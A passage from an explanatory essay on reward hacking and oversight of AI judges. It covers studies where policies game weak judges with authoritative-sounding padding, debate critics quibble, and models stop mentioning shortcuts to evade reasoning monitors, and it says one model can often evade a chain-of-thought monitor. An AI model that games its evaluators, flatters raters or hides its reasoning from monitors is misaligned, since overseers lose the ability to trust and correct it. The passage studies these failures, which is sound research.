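The accepted wrong answers were mostly fluent solutions with a slip in the arithmetic or the set-up. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the larger model's accuracy rose by 5.4 percentage points, but the smaller model showed no clear gain. The smaller model's accuracy may therefore have stayed flat under the best judge because the training was short, not because of the judge.

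Wang also asked whether the judge's own quality matters more than its lead over the model it judges. In one comparison, the judge with the larger lead lost half its ability to reject wrong answers 3.5 times sooner than the other judge. This counts against the idea that a judge's lead protects it, but 12 pairings were too few to separate the two explanations. Size did not guarantee quality. Judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters from three model families lost 37%, 67% and 85% of their ability to reject wrong answers.

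The evidence on stronger policies is mixed.

- *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on medical questions against a weak judge. For all three, a reference panel of judges rejected about 39% of the credit newly given by the weak judge at the first check, and about 25 percentage points more by the end. The larger models still earned higher scores from the panel.
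- In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), larger models exploited the reward less. Even so, the rate was 11.9% for a model with 32 billion parameters, an improved reward and clean data.
- Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found that larger policies could go wrong sooner. They trained models to write stories, using judges that reasoned before giving a verdict. The quality of the largest model's stories, as rated by a separate reference judge, peaked after about 130 steps. A model half its size peaked after about 320, and smaller ones near the end of the run, at about 460. The largest model also reached the highest peak.

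These results don't support a simple rule that more capable systems exploit their judges more. But Wang notes that results from only two policy sizes can't rule out a threshold at which behaviour changes suddenly. Wang cites a 2022 study by Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt in which more capable agents exploited flawed rewards more, sometimes with abrupt shifts in behaviour.

Better judges seem to help, but a designer has to know which judge is better. Raychev and colleagues found that judges that reasoned first were more accurate on a fixed set of stories. Yet in seven of eight comparisons, judges trained to answer immediately produced policies with a higher peak rating. An earlier version of one judge also produced a better policy than a later version, though its accuracy was 79.2% rather than 82.3%. The reference judge that gave the ratings also answered immediately, which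 may have biased it towards policies trained with immediate judges. When a different model compared 80 pairs of stories, it preferred those from the immediate judges in 42, which is too close to half to settle the question.

One possible reason accuracy misleads is that a judge can be right for bad reasons. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, asked 19 leading models to choose between answers and explain their choices. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini chose correctly about equally often, but o3-mini matched almost 50% fewer of the human experts' reasons. The best models matched only about 40% of those reasons. A judge that relies on formatting may do well until a system learns to produce good formatting with bad content.

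### When the evaluator gains strength too

To address the evaluator's limits, Christiano proposes starting with a simple agent and a simple overseer and making both more capable in parallel. He argues that this works if simple overseers approve of the change and can recognise appropriate improvements. The second condition is hard to meet, because an overseer who struggles to judge plans may also struggle to tell who would judge them better.

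Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested a way to give the evaluator more help as the agent becomes more capable. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on hard mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge could solve about 66% of the problems itself. The trained model started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

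When the model only had to convince the judge, its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined while its reward kept rising. It learned to sway the judge by adding authoritative-sounding text. The judge's assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that earned reward for persuading the judge that the solution was wrong. Accuracy then reached 74.7% and stayed near that level for much longer. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that result and the 72.6% peak.

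Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning at length. The model exploited this judge faster, but an extra round in which the solver replied to the critic nearly made up for the judge's weakness. This is encouraging for an evaluator who becomes less capable than the agent, because the agent's own ability supplies the missing criticism.

The critic can exploit the judge too. In early trials without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length. Kenton and colleagues think the players will probably exploit the judge unless designers restrict them. The problems also had definite answers, and a judge may find it harder to tell good arguments from merely persuasive ones when the question is about values.

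Another approach leaves the evaluator as she is and interprets her feedback more carefully. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) discusses an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators who watched a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. If the designer knows that the evaluators believed the hand had grasped the ball, their approval is evidence that grasping is good, and the agent can learn this even though they were wrong about what happened.

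In Lang and Forré's theory, an evaluator's score adds up, for each feature she cares about, how strongly she believes the feature is present times how much she values it. A designer who knows her beliefs can work out her values from her scores, but only if her beliefs vary enough. Suppose she always thinks that a firm grip is also a safe one, and gives 5 points to the pair. The designer can't tell whether she values them at 5 and 0 or at 2 and 3. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if her beliefs, taken together, cover every combination of features that can occur. The more an agent can do that she doesn't understand, the harder it is to know what she believes about it. They suggest using large AI models to approximate her beliefs, but have not tested this.

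### Ideal maximisers and trained systems

The indifference theorems describe an agent that maximises its expected reward according to its own model of the world. A trained network may be nothing like this. Training strengthens behaviour that has earned reward, so the network may end up with the intended goal, another goal that earned just as much reward, or a collection of habits with no single goal. Christiano compares this to evolution, which selected people for reproductive success without making them reliably maximise it.

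This gap can make a trained system safer than the theorems suggest. An ideal agent with a riggable reward will manipulate people whenever that increases its reward, but a trained one may never try it, and training can't reinforce what the system never does. A language model can describe how to bribe a rater without ever having offered a bribe. It's hard to know how reassuring this is. Threats and bribes may just be poor ways for a present-day model to get high ratings, and subtler methods, such as telling raters what they already believe, are harder to notice because the raters would have to be the ones to object.

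The gap can also make the system more dangerous. Even if training rewards only depend on a hypothetical verdict, the system may learn to pursue the actual verdict, since the two usually agree.

The theorems carry over best as a claim about training. If manipulating people never changes the reward calculated in training, then training has no systematic tendency to reinforce manipulation, however capable the system becomes. The debate experiments suggest that pressure from reward is strong. When Kenton and colleagues told the solver to give wrong answers, training against the judge overrode the instruction, and accuracy recovered to a similar peak. They also told the critic to confirm correct solutions but rewarded it for defeating the solver, and it learned to quibble. These results show how reward shapes behaviour during training, but not what a system will do when it meets an opportunity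 that training never offered.

Developers can find out by reading the system's written reasoning only if training hasn't taught the system to write reasoning that looks good. If the evaluator also judges the written reasoning when penalizing shortcuts, the system can avoid the penalty by no longer mentioning its shortcuts, even if it takes as many as before.

According to thezvi, Argon's reasoning is readable by default. The model can often evade a monitor that reads this reasoning when it has an incentive to, but doing so makes it worse at hard tasks. This loss of performance gives developers some protection for now, but the loss will shrink if models learn to do more reasoning without writing it down.
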